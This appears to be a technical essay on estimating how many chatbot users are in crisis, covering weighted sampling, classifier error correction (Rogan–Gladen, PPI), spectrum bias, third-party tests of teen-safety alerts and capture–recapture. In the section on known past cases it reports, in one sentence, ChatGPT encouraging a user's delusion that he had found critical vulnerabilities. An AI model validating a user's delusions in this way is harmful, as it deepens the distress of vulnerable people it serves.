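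Another approach is to estimate the probability of an episode at each classifier score and add up these probabilities over all user-weeks. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) does this for posts that break a site's rules, using a small labelled set. This uses labels efficiently, but the total depends heavily on the probabilities estimated for the lowest scores. For the 900,000 low-scoring user-weeks above, a probability of 0.01% gives 90 episodes and 0.05% gives 450, and finding out which is closer requires labelling user-weeks from that group.

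### Pinterest's production system

The most complete public description of such a system in daily use comes from Pinterest, where Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that go to posts violating a policy. Each post gets a sampling weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here C is the number of views the post received that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero, and posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. In production, both exponents are 1, so a post scored 0.8 is about eight times as likely to enter the sample as one scored 0.1 with the same number of views.

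Dividing a post's weight by the sum of all weights gives p, its chance of selection on each draw. With Y equal to 1 for a violating post and 0 for any other, the estimated prevalence is:

θ̂ = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

Both sums cover only the sampled posts. Posts with high risk scores were more likely to be sampled, and dividing by p corrects for this.

The team never uses the risk score as a label, so if Pinterest retrained its safety models and they flagged twice as many posts, a count of flags would double but the prevalence estimate would stay the same on average. When the team replaces the scoring model, they calculate prevalence with both the old and new scores and check that the results agree within their uncertainty.

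A language model labels the posts, following a written policy and a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before a measurement goes live, the team compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers and requires the difference to be within a set tolerance. Afterwards, reviewers check a random part of the daily sample, and the team periodically retests the model on expert-labelled posts. If an unusual rise triggers an alert, experts re-examine the posts that contributed most to it. The team uses the labels only for measurement, and they do not affect users or their posts.

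At Pinterest, weighting by risk raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone. Daily samples typically ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 posts. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't judge how rare the violations were.

#### When the weighting is too aggressive

If favouring risky posts helps, favouring them more strongly might seem even better. Dobi and colleagues tested this on 300,000 simulated posts, about 0.5% of them violating, by repeatedly drawing samples of 10,000 with different values of γ. They also calculated the effective sample size, which expresses how much precision uneven weights cost:

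effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa²

Here a is the weight of each sampled item in the estimate. If 990 items have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100, the effective sample size is only 39, because those ten items make up about half of the total weight.

| γ | Effective sample size from 10,000 labels | Width of 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 1.0 |
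| 2 | 800 | about 0.85 |
| 4 | about 100 | 2.9 |

At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, compared with 1.9% at γ = 1, but the interval was almost three times as wide. This is because a violating post with a low score is almost never sampled at γ = 4, and one that is sampled counts for a very large number of views. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that produces enough violations.

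The effective sample size can also be misleading. It fell by more than half between γ = 0 and γ = 1, but the estimate became much more precise because the sample contained more violations. In another simulation, less accurate risk scores left the estimates unbiased and the effective sample size almost unchanged, but the intervals widened by up to 63% and the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. An analyst should therefore monitor both the effective sample size and the share of violations.

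### From public images to private conversations

The sampling method transfers to chatbots. A lab can use its crisis classifier's score as s, draw user-weeks with known probabilities, label them by a separate process, and divide each label by its user-week's probability of being drawn. The formula doesn't include views, because every user-week counts once. If the 6- to 11-fold gain also carried over, finding 100 episodes at a prevalence of 0.05% would take roughly 18,000 to 33,000 labels instead of 200,000. Those 100 episodes would give a less precise estimate than 100 from a simple random sample, because their weights differ.

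The gain may well not carry over to crisis conversations. Labelling a popular image once covers all of its views, whereas each conversation involves only one person. The simulated violations were also about ten times as common as crises would be at a rate of 0.05%. Some people in crisis write in ways that classifiers miss, like the Ash user who referred to self-harm in coded shapes and colours. That user-week would probably have a low score and a very large weight.

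Privacy is the bigger obstacle. Pinterest's labellers see a post and its metadata but not the user's identity, and experts can look at a doubtful image again. To label a user-week, someone has to link one person's conversations and read them, and they may describe a personal crisis. Phang and colleagues avoided human reading by running automated classifiers and storing only the resulting categories, linked to an internal user identifier. A lab could draw a probability sample that way, but experts could not check the labels without the conversations.

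As a compromise, experts could check only conversations from users who agreed to share them for research. This would measure the labeller's errors only for those users, who may write differently from everyone else. A lab could instead let a few clinicians read a small random sample under strict access rules. This gives better evidence but intrudes on users' privacy, and the lab should tell users about it in advance.

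### Sampling users before messages

A random sample of messages is the wrong basis for estimating a percentage of users, because someone who sends 1,000 messages a week is 100 times as likely to be drawn as someone who sends ten. It does work for estimating what share of messages are about a topic such as cooking. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that OpenAI's general study of ChatGPT usage drew this kind of sample, with 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations.

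Suppose 90% of users send ten messages a week and 0.05% of them are in crisis, while the other 10% send 200 a week and 0.5% are in crisis. Overall, 0.095% of users are in crisis. If an analyst draws random messages and checks whether each sender is in crisis, the estimate is 0.36%, almost four times too high. Real users may differ in a similar way. Phang and colleagues found that heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode triggered some classifiers of emotional cues more than twice as often as randomly selected voice users.

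The analyst should draw users first and then examine everything each one wrote during the week being studied. An analyst who read only a fifth of a person's messages would miss a single statement of intent four times out of five. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so their rates apply to conversations and can't be converted into a share of users.

Drawing users also avoids counting the same information repeatedly. Messages from one person resemble each other, so ten messages from one user reveal less about the population than one message from each of ten users. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* gives the standard formula for this loss, the design effect:

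design effect = 1 + ICC × (m − 1)

In this formula, m is the number of units sampled per cluster, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar units in the same cluster are. In the German survey, the clusters were places, and earlier data suggested an ICC between 0.005 and 0.036. Crisis messages probably cluster much more strongly by user. With an ICC of 0.3 and ten messages per user, the design effect is 3.7, so 200,000 messages give about as much precision as 54,000 independent ones. Adding users improves precision much more than adding messages from the same users.

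Clustering also matters when a lab combines several weeks. Four user-weeks from one person in a long crisis are not four independent observations. The analyst should treat each user as one unit when calculating uncertainty, for example by repeatedly resampling users with all their weeks.

### Deleted and excluded conversations

Weighting can't correct for conversations that had no chance of selection. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's usage study left out education and business accounts. If the crisis figures also leave out these accounts, they don't cover students who use ChatGPT through a university.

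Deletion is harder to handle because it may depend on the crisis itself. Someone who has written about suicide may delete the conversation so that their family won't find it. Suppose the analyst draws 1,000 of the hypothetical service's 5,000 flagged user-weeks, but users have already deleted the relevant conversations from 150 of them. Labellers confirm episodes in 85 of the remaining 850, again a tenth. If none of the 150 contained an episode, the flagged group adds 0.04 percentage points to the total prevalence. If all of them did, it adds 0.12 percentage points.

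Sampling daily instead of at the end of the month would leave less time for deletions. The lab shouldn't keep deleted text just to improve its estimate, but it can record how many of the selected user-weeks were unavailable. It should record this separately for flagged and unflagged user-weeks, because a higher share of deletions among the flagged ones would suggest that the missing conversations differ from the rest.

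## Correcting the count for classifier error

Once labellers have read a sample of user-weeks, the analyst can estimate the classifier's error rates and use them to convert the share of user-weeks it flags into an estimate of the share that contain an episode. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models that grade text.

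### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The apparent prevalence, written a here, combines correct and false flags:

a = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives a = f + (r − f)θ. Subtracting f and dividing by r − f gives the correction:

θ = (a − f) / (r − f)

The numerator removes the false flags, and the denominator scales up the rest to account for missed episodes. Subtracting f removes slightly too much, because only user-weeks without an episode can produce a false flag. Dividing by r − f instead of r corrects for this. In a crisis count, f is so small that r − f is almost equal to r.

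Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 0.15% of user-weeks and catches 80% of episodes. Labellers have also confirmed 10,000 user-weeks as free of any episode, and the classifier had flagged five of them, so f is 0.05%. The corrected prevalence is

θ = (0.15% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%) = 0.125%

A third of the flags are false, but the classifier also misses some episodes, so the corrected figure is only a sixth below the apparent one.

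### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Five false flags in 10,000 give only an imprecise estimate of f, with a 95% interval from about 0.016% to 0.117%. Even if a and r are known exactly, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.17% at the lower end of that interval and 0.04% at the upper end, a fourfold range.

Uncertainty in the sensitivity affects the estimate less. If the 80% comes from flagging 40 of 50 known episodes, its interval is about 66% to 90%, and θ ranges only from 0.15% to 0.11% across it.

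When the three quantities come from independent samples, this approximation combines their uncertainty:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(a) + (1 − θ)² Var(f) + θ² Var(r)] / (r − f)²

The variance of r is multiplied by θ², which is tiny for a rare condition, while the variance of f counts almost in full. In the example, if a comes from one million user-weeks, f accounts for almost 90% of the total variance, r for about 9% and a for about 3%, so running the classifier on more users would barely reduce the total.

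The approximation gives a symmetric interval, which suits a count of five poorly. It is better to simulate by drawing a, r and f many times from their plausible ranges, correcting each draw and taking the middle 95% of the results. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) did something similar in *AuAu* when they measured how often language models endorse authoritarian statements. They resampled the models' answers together with the human labels used to estimate the grader's errors. One model's corrected rate was 79%, with an interval from 52% to 100%. That interval is discouragingly wide, but leaving out the uncertainty in the error rates would only have hidden how imprecise the estimate was.

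The analyst could narrow the range in the crisis example by confirming 50,000 negatives instead of 10,000. If 25 of them were falsely flagged, the uncertainty in f would leave θ between about 0.10% and 0.15%.

There is a much cheaper way if labellers can read the flagged user-weeks themselves. The correct flags are the apparent prevalence times the precision, so

θ = a × precision / r

Suppose labellers read 1,000 randomly chosen flags and confirm 667. The interval for precision is about 64% to 70%, which puts θ between 0.12% and 0.13% if r is known to be 80%. With a tenth as many labels, the uncertainty from false flags is about ten times smaller, because labellers read no user-weeks that the classifier had correctly left unflagged. The estimate is still subject to the uncertainty in r.

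The Rogan–Gladen formula is most useful when nobody can label the current flags, for example because of privacy rules. Precision measured on another population can't be used instead, because precision changes with prevalence. The values of r and f from another population might still apply, though often they don't.

### When the answer is negative

The formula gives a negative prevalence if a is smaller than f, that is, if the classifier raises fewer flags than its assumed false positive rate predicts. For example, if f is 0.05% and only 0.04% of user-weeks are flagged, θ is about −0.01%. This can happen by chance when the true rate is close to zero, but it can also happen because f is wrong for these conversations.

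Many analysts would replace a negative estimate with zero, which is reasonable for a single headline figure but biases the average of a series upward. If the true rate were zero, about half of the weekly estimates would be negative by chance, and setting those to zero before averaging would produce a positive rate even though there were no episodes. The analyst should keep the original negative estimate and its interval in the records, and check whether f still applies.

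The error rates published by McBain and colleagues for their classifier of mental health conversations produce a negative result. Their expansive definition gave 4.90%, and they reported a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, so the corrected share is

(4.90% − 5%) / (87% − 5%) = −0.12%

Taken at face value, this would mean that none of the 620,699 conversations discussed mental health. But the sensitivity, specificity and precision reported from the same validation are consistent with each other only if the human reviewers labeled about 10% of the 370 validation conversations, or roughly 38, as positive. If those 370 were a random sample of the full set, the direct estimate would be about 10%, double the published figure.

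The error rates from the validation may not apply to the 4.90% figure. The article doesn't establish that the yes-or-no label in the validation matches the topicality rule used to produce that figure, or that both used the same pool of conversations. The mismatch between 10% and 4.90% suggests that the label, the threshold or the sample differs.

So the −0.12% doesn't show that the true share is near zero, and the 10% is not a better estimate. Even with a perfect match, the correction would be too imprecise to be much use. The specificity was estimated from about 330 negatives, which puts the false positive rate f between roughly 3% and 8%. At 3%, the corrected share would be 2.3%.

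### The Santa Clara antibody survey

This problem was central to a well-known dispute over COVID-19. In early April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for how the volunteers differed from the county's population, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. That implied a fatality rate of 0.12–0.2%, well below the 0.5–1% estimated elsewhere.

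Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the data. The evidence on specificity came from 401 samples known to be negative, two of which had tested positive. That is a false positive rate of 0.5%, which would account for about 17 of the 50 positives. But the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, and a rate of 1.5% would account for all 50.

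Gelman and Carpenter fitted a model that let sensitivity, specificity and prevalence all vary within what the data allowed. It gave a 95% interval for prevalence of 0% to 1.8%, before adjusting for who had volunteered. The survey was therefore compatible with either a substantial number of undetected infections or almost none. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) shows the same loss of precision, with an interval of 1.11–1.97% when the test was treated as perfect and 0.20–3.50% after a standard allowance for its errors.

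The survey team later added data from more validation studies. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* lists their revised estimates as 1.2% (0.7–1.8%) without demographic weights and 2.8% (1.3–4.7%) with them. The extra data helped, but the team pooled 13 studies of specificity as if the test had the same error rate in each, and Gelman and Carpenter point out that the results varied too much for that. When Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates differ between studies, with only weak assumptions about how much, the interval for prevalence widened to 0–16%. The upper end was high because sensitivity was uncertain, with only three studies to estimate it from. When they assumed that the rates varied modestly, the interval narrowed to 0.1–2.1%.

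False positives are harder to correct for with a crisis classifier than with the antibody test, because the rate being estimated is lower. The apparent rate in Santa Clara was 1.5%, ten times OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent. If the classifier's false positive rate were measured on a sample the same size as the antibody test's, we could infer almost nothing about a rate of 0.15% from the data.

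Most of the COVID-19 antibody studies reviewed in *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates* did not correct for test errors, although epidemiologists knew the correction well. About a third of papers in high-impact journals made the correction, compared with 16% in other journals. Of the papers in other journals, 41% neither corrected for the test's sensitivity and specificity nor reported them.

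### Other ways to combine flags and labels

Rogan–Gladen is one of several methods, and often not the best one. To compare them, suppose the hypothetical classifier has run on many millions of user-weeks and flagged 0.15%. Labellers have read a random sample of 20,000 user-weeks, with these results:

| | Episode | No episode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 19,965 |

The simplest estimate, which doesn't use the classifier, is 25/20,000 = 0.125%. Rogan–Gladen gives the same answer with r = 20/25 and f = 10/19,975.

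Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the classifier's figure for everyone and subtracts its average error in the labelled sample:

θ̂ = a − (1/m) Σ (flag − label)

The sum runs over the m labelled user-weeks, and flag and label are each 1 or 0. The formula does not use r or f. Here the classifier flagged 30 of the 20,000 labelled user-weeks and labellers found 25 episodes, so the estimate is 0.15% − 5/20,000, which is again 0.125%.

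A refinement called PPI++ controls how far the estimate relies on the classifier:

θ̂ = share of episodes in the sample + λ × (a − share flagged in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. When the condition is rare and there are far more flags than labels, the best λ is close to the classifier's precision, which is about 0.67 here.

All these methods give the same estimate, 0.125%, because the sample happened to contain exactly the expected number of flags, but they differ in precision. The estimate in the last row of the next table uses the same number of labels, but 1,000 come from flagged user-weeks and 19,000 from the rest, and the labels are then weighted. The intervals are approximate.

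| Method, with 20,000 labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Random labels alone | 0.076–0.174% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.079–0.171% |
| PPI | 0.087–0.163% |
| PPI++ | 0.092–0.158% |
| Weighted estimate from separate samples | 0.102–0.148% |

Rogan–Gladen hardly improves on ignoring the classifier, because it divides by a sensitivity estimated from 25 episodes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels no method does better than PPI++ with the best λ. Both results assume that the labelled items are a random sample, so they don't rule out the gain in the last row, which comes from choosing which items to label.

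If more than half the flags are false, ordinary PPI estimates crisis counts less precisely than the labelled sample alone. This is because PPI's variance depends on the number of false flags and missed episodes in that sample, while the variance of the labels-only estimate depends on the number of episodes. PPI++ avoids this problem by lowering λ.

#### Choosing a method

A lab that can sample and label its own conversations from the week in question should use the weighted estimate, because it doesn't assume that error rates measured elsewhere still apply. If random labels already exist, perhaps from a general audit, PPI++ uses them efficiently.

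Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, applied this kind of correction to 2,977 sensitive incident logs from a British police force. A language model sorted sections of the logs by how strongly they suggested mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. The researchers reviewed 250 sections, worked out how often each label should have been a different one, and used those probabilities to relabel the whole collection 10,000 times.

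| Indicator | Share of incidents, model | Share after correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4–26.7%) |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3–10.3%) |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7–6.5%) |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1–4.0%) |

The model had counted hotel and hospital stays as signs of homelessness, and the correction cut the homelessness count by more than two-thirds. However, the interval is probably too narrow. There were no missed cases among the 171 reviewed sections that the model had labeled as not involving homelessness, so none of the 10,000 repetitions could include one. By the rule of three, up to about 1.8% of such sections could be misses. At that rate, the 2,687 incidents that the model labeled this way would include as many as 47 missed cases, on top of the corrected total of 87. The review sample was also chosen to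 cover each type of label, not drawn at random from the whole collection.

Bayesian models work well when the error rates come from separate test sets, as in Santa Clara. The analyst gives θ, r and f each a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and the model updates all three together. The prevalence estimate can't fall below zero, and it automatically reflects the uncertainty in r and f. But when rates are low, even a prior that looks neutral can shift the estimate. A uniform prior on f, which treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, in effect adds one imaginary false flag. With five real ones, that raises the average estimate of f from 0.05% to 0.06% and lowers θ from 0.125% to about 0.11%. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should show how it changes under other reasonable priors.

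Another option is to add up each user-week's calibrated score, which is its estimated probability of an episode, though the lowest scores remain the weak point.

A method can get the total right and still get comparisons between groups wrong. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested these methods on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Experts had labelled each sentence for the values it appeals to, such as security or achievement. Averaging calibrated scores got the overall number of mentions almost exactly right, but shrank the differences between manifestos and news by about a third. Correcting counts with the classifier's overall error rates also got the total about right, but inflated those differences 2.6- to 3.9-fold.

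The inflation arose because the classifier's error rates differed between the two groups. For example, it wrongly applied the label for concern for the welfare of others in society to 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that did not express this value, but to only 2.8% of such news sentences. Using a few dozen labelled documents from each group worked much better. When Yeste and Rosso compared documents by original language, this method found 86% of the clear differences, while plain counts found 49%.

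The same thing could easily happen in a comparison of teenagers and adults. Suppose 0.125% of each group are in crisis and the classifier catches 80% of them, but teenagers write more fiction, so f is 0.09% for them and 0.05% for adults. Correcting both groups with the adult rate gives 0.125% for adults and 0.175% for teenagers. A lab would then report that teenagers were 40% more likely to be in crisis, even though the true rates were the same.

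### Error rates from another test set or month

Developers usually add extra crisis messages and similar-looking harmless ones to a test set to make it useful for training and debugging. Error rates from such a set can mislead in either direction. The difficult harmless messages raise the false positive rate, f, as in the NVIDIA dataset, where Verily's filter had a rate of 14.1%. Even the same filter's 0.8% rate on simulated messages would make the corrected prevalence negative if the apparent prevalence were 0.15%.

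Estimated sensitivity tends to be too high if the positive examples in the test set are the clearest ones. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) explains that it can make an antibody test's sensitivity look higher than it is, so that researchers underestimate how many people had been infected. Suppose a crisis classifier catches 95% of the positive examples in a test set where they are all explicit statements, but 60% of the episodes that occur in practice. Dividing by 95% instead of 60% makes the corrected prevalence more than a third too low.

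Weighting can correct for the enrichment if the examples were sampled from the service's own conversations with known probabilities, but not if a developer wrote them or picked them by hand.

Error rates also change over time. Suppose a popular television drama about suicide prompts a wave of fan fiction, and f rises from 0.05% to 0.07% while the true prevalence stays at 0.125%. The apparent prevalence rises to 0.17%. An analyst who corrects it with last month's f will report 0.15%, a false increase of one fifth in the number of people in crisis. A new version of the chatbot can also change the error rates, because its replies are part of the text that the classifier reads and may change how users write.

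The best protection is to label a few flagged and unflagged user-weeks every month. One month's sample may be too small to estimate f well, but a Bayesian model can let the rate vary by month while using data from the other months to help estimate it. Gelman and Carpenter did the same across validation studies.

### Ways to learn the sensitivity

A random sample of user-weeks gives the most trustworthy evidence on missed episodes, but few user-weeks contain an episode. In the example, the 20,000 labels included only 25 episodes. The classifier had caught 20 of them, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 59% to 93%.

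#### Known past cases

Another source is people whose crises are known from other evidence, such as a lawsuit, a complaint or a hospital record. With permission, the lab can run the classifier on their old conversations. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, did this for Allan Brooks, whose transcripts ran to more than a million words. Brooks spent nearly a month believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities and that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him.

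This is good evidence that the tools could recognise the problem in that case, but weak evidence about their sensitivity in general. The tools flagged the chatbot's messages, not the user's condition. A classifier also has thousands of chances to flag the user in a conversation that long, and newspapers are much less likely to report briefer crises.

A larger collection of known cases would help, though even if the classifier flagged ten out of ten, that would still be consistent with a true sensitivity of 74%. The cases must also have been found without the classifier. If the lab knows about them because the classifier flagged them, the measured sensitivity will be 100% no matter how many other cases the classifier missed.

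#### Scripted users

Testers can also write the conversations themselves. They know what each script contains, so nobody has to infer whether a real person was in danger, and they can vary one feature at a time. For example, they can state the same plan openly, as a joke or in code, or place it within a long conversation about homework. Scripts can quickly reveal kinds of statements the classifier misses, but testers can't use them to estimate overall sensitivity unless they know how common each kind is among real episodes, which they would have to learn from real conversations.

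In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published a large test of this kind, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. It covers more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August. Testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no parent account received an alert.

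Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes conversations of 15, 30 and 60 minutes that triggered no alert. The wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but four alerts are weak evidence. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a lower count, presumably for one part of the testing.

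OpenAI said that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours, and that much of the testing of alerts took place before the link was active (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). It called the findings inaccurate for this reason, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), which also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts (NPR, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

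Siegel's reply answers part of the objection, but "several" is too vague for an estimate. If 13 accounts had been properly linked and all had qualified for an alert, the absence of any alerts would make an alert rate above about 21% unlikely. With only four such accounts, that limit would be 53%. The institute could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how long each account had been linked before its test conversation began.

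Even if run perfectly, this test would not measure the sensitivity of a classifier used for counting. An alert reaches a parent only if the classifier flags the conversation, the case meets OpenAI's standard for an alert, the accounts are linked and the notification arrives. OpenAI describes these alerts as being for "limited high-risk situations", so it may deliberately send no alert for many true episodes. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of episodes, 30% of those meet the standard, and linking and delivery work 80% of the time. Parents would then receive alerts for about 22% of episodes, while a count based on the same classifier would include 90%.

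The units also differ. One conversation contains many prompts but may call for only one alert, so two alerts in 450 prompts does not mean a sensitivity of 0.4%. To measure the counting classifier's sensitivity, OpenAI would have to run the same scripts and check its internal flags, which outside testers can't see.

### A judge that flagged nothing

A classifier can fail so completely that its count cannot be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automated assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each test conversation, and an automatic check was supposed to mark the failures. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check marked none, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects.

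When the apparent prevalence is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is −f, so the corrected figure can't be above zero whatever the sensitivity. Zero flags can still be informative if the sensitivity is known to be high. If a check catches 80% of defective conversations and flags none in 100, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 4%. The check used here had missed all 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero. Its zero flags were therefore compatible with any true rate, and only the human review gave any information about how common the defects were.

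The language model had identified many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125. But the developers had connected the final check only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, so the check never used the model's quality scores or notes. A lab could make the same mistake with a crisis count, for instance if an update renamed a category and the weekly tally kept looking for the old name. Sending a few scripted crisis messages through the whole system each week, and removing them from the count afterwards, would reveal the fault before anyone published a false count of zero.

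## Combining several imperfect detectors

A second detector can reveal that a weekly tally has broken, and it can also say something about the cases the first one missed. Most labs have several sources of cases:

- a classifier that scores each message;
- a language model that reads whole conversations or user-weeks;
- reports from users, relatives or friends;
- escalations by support or safety staff.

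People report different cases from those that software flags, and usually far fewer. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They note that many harms go unreported and that some users don't report content they were looking for. If someone confides only in a chatbot, there may be nobody else who could file a report.

Two simple ways to combine detectors are to count the user-weeks that any of them flagged (the union) or that all of them flagged (the intersection). Suppose a service has one million user-weeks, 1,000 of which contain an episode. The classifier finds 600 of the episodes and wrongly flags 200 other user-weeks. A language model that separately reads all the conversations finds 400 and also wrongly flags 200. Both detectors find 240 of the same episodes, but they share no false flags. The union is then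 1,160 user-weeks and the intersection is 240, compared with the true count of 1,000.

The union is only 16% too high because the 240 episodes that both detectors missed happen to offset part of the 400 false flags. If the lab adds family reports, which find 100 episodes and 50 false alarms, the union rises to 1,234 and the intersection falls to about 24. Adding detectors can only increase the union and reduce the intersection, so either number can change a lot from one month to the next even if the true number of episodes stays the same.

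### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases appear on none of them. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of cases on two lists, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first estimates the first list's sensitivity:

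m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N

Solving for N gives

N = n₁n₂/m

The classifier caught 240 of the language model's 400 confirmed episodes above, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all episodes, its 600 confirmed episodes imply a total of 600/0.6 = 1,000.

The formula is unstable when few cases are on both lists, and it has no answer when m is zero. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of two sources of case reports, uses a version by Chapman that reduces the bias from small samples:

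N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 999, with a 95% interval of about 937 to 1,061.

That interval is meaningful only if several conditions hold. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which links hospital records to a French database of drug side effects, lists them: every case must be real and meet the same definition in both sources; the sources must cover the same closed population and period; all cases must be equally easy to capture; the matches between sources must be complete and correct; and the sources must be independent. The next table shows how the estimate changes when two of these conditions fail.

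| Situation | n₁ | n₂ | m | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases only | 600 | 400 | 240 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each list also has 200 false positives, none shared | 800 | 600 | 240 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Another 1,000 veiled cases that neither detector can catch | 600 | 400 | 240 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

#### False positives

In the second row, the false positives make both lists longer without adding to the overlap, which inflates the estimate of unseen cases. When the lists have no false positives in common, the estimate equals the true total divided by the product of the two lists' precisions. Here that is 1,000/(0.75 × 0.667) = 2,000. If each list had a precision of 40%, the estimate would be more than six times the true total. Reviewers therefore have to confirm every case on both lists before capture–recapture can be used.

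Failed matches have a similar effect. A relative's report may give the user's name but not their account. If the lab fails to match 40 of the 240 shared cases, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

#### Cases that are hard to catch

The veiled cases in the third row never appear in the data, so they change neither the estimate nor its interval. The problem is nearly as bad if the detectors catch 6% and 4% of the 1,000 veiled cases instead of none. The lists then contain 660 and 440 cases, with about 242 on both, and the estimate is about 1,200 when the true number is 2,000.

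The estimate is instead too high if the detectors specialise in different kinds of case. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of 1,000 explicit cases and 20% of 1,000 veiled ones, while family reports do the reverse. Each list then has 1,000 cases, but only 320 are on both, so the estimate is 3,125 when the true total is 2,000.

### Dependence and referral

Two detectors that read the same text will usually find the same easy cases. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. Let φ be the second detector's chance of catching a case that the first one caught, divided by its chance of catching a case that the first one missed. In the notation used here,

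N = n₁ + φ × n₁(n₂ − m)/m

For the two lists of confirmed cases, this is 600 + 400φ.

| φ | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The language model is half as likely to catch what the classifier caught | 800 |
| 1 | The lists are independent | 1,000 |
| 2 | It is twice as likely to catch what the classifier caught | 1,400 |
| 5 | It is five times as likely | 2,600 |

All four rows fit the counts exactly. φ depends on the cases that neither detector found, so the lists contain no information about it. Zhang and colleagues note that positive dependence is common in practice, so the usual formula tends to give too low an estimate.

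Referral is a simple cause of dependence between two lists. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) compares it to netting some fish, setting a few aside and then counting them in the second catch, and calls such cases "precaptured". The same thing happens whenever a lab's classifier sends conversations to the staff whose escalations form the other list.

Suppose staff would find 200 of the 1,000 episodes on their own, and 120 of those are also among the classifier's 600. The estimate is then 1,000, which is correct. Now suppose staff also receive a random 150 of the classifier's cases. They would have found 30 of these anyway, so the other 120 increase their list to 320 and the overlap to 240, and the estimate falls to 800.

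The lab can correct this by removing the 150 referred cases from both lists, estimating the rest from what remains (450 × 170/90 = 850), and adding the 150 back to get 1,000. Removing them only from the staff list also removes the 30 cases that staff would have found on their own, which raises the estimate to 1,133. The correction works only if the lab recorded where each escalation came from and the referred cases were a random selection. If the classifier refers its most alarming cases, some bias will remain.

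In two-stage screening, the language model reads only what the classifier flagged, so every case it confirms is also on the classifier's list. This makes m equal to n₂, and the formula returns n₁ no matter how many episodes the classifier missed.

One detector can also make another less likely to catch the same case. If a flag triggers a helpline message and the user gets help, a worried relative may never need to write to the company. That reduces the overlap between flags and relatives' reports, which raises the estimate.

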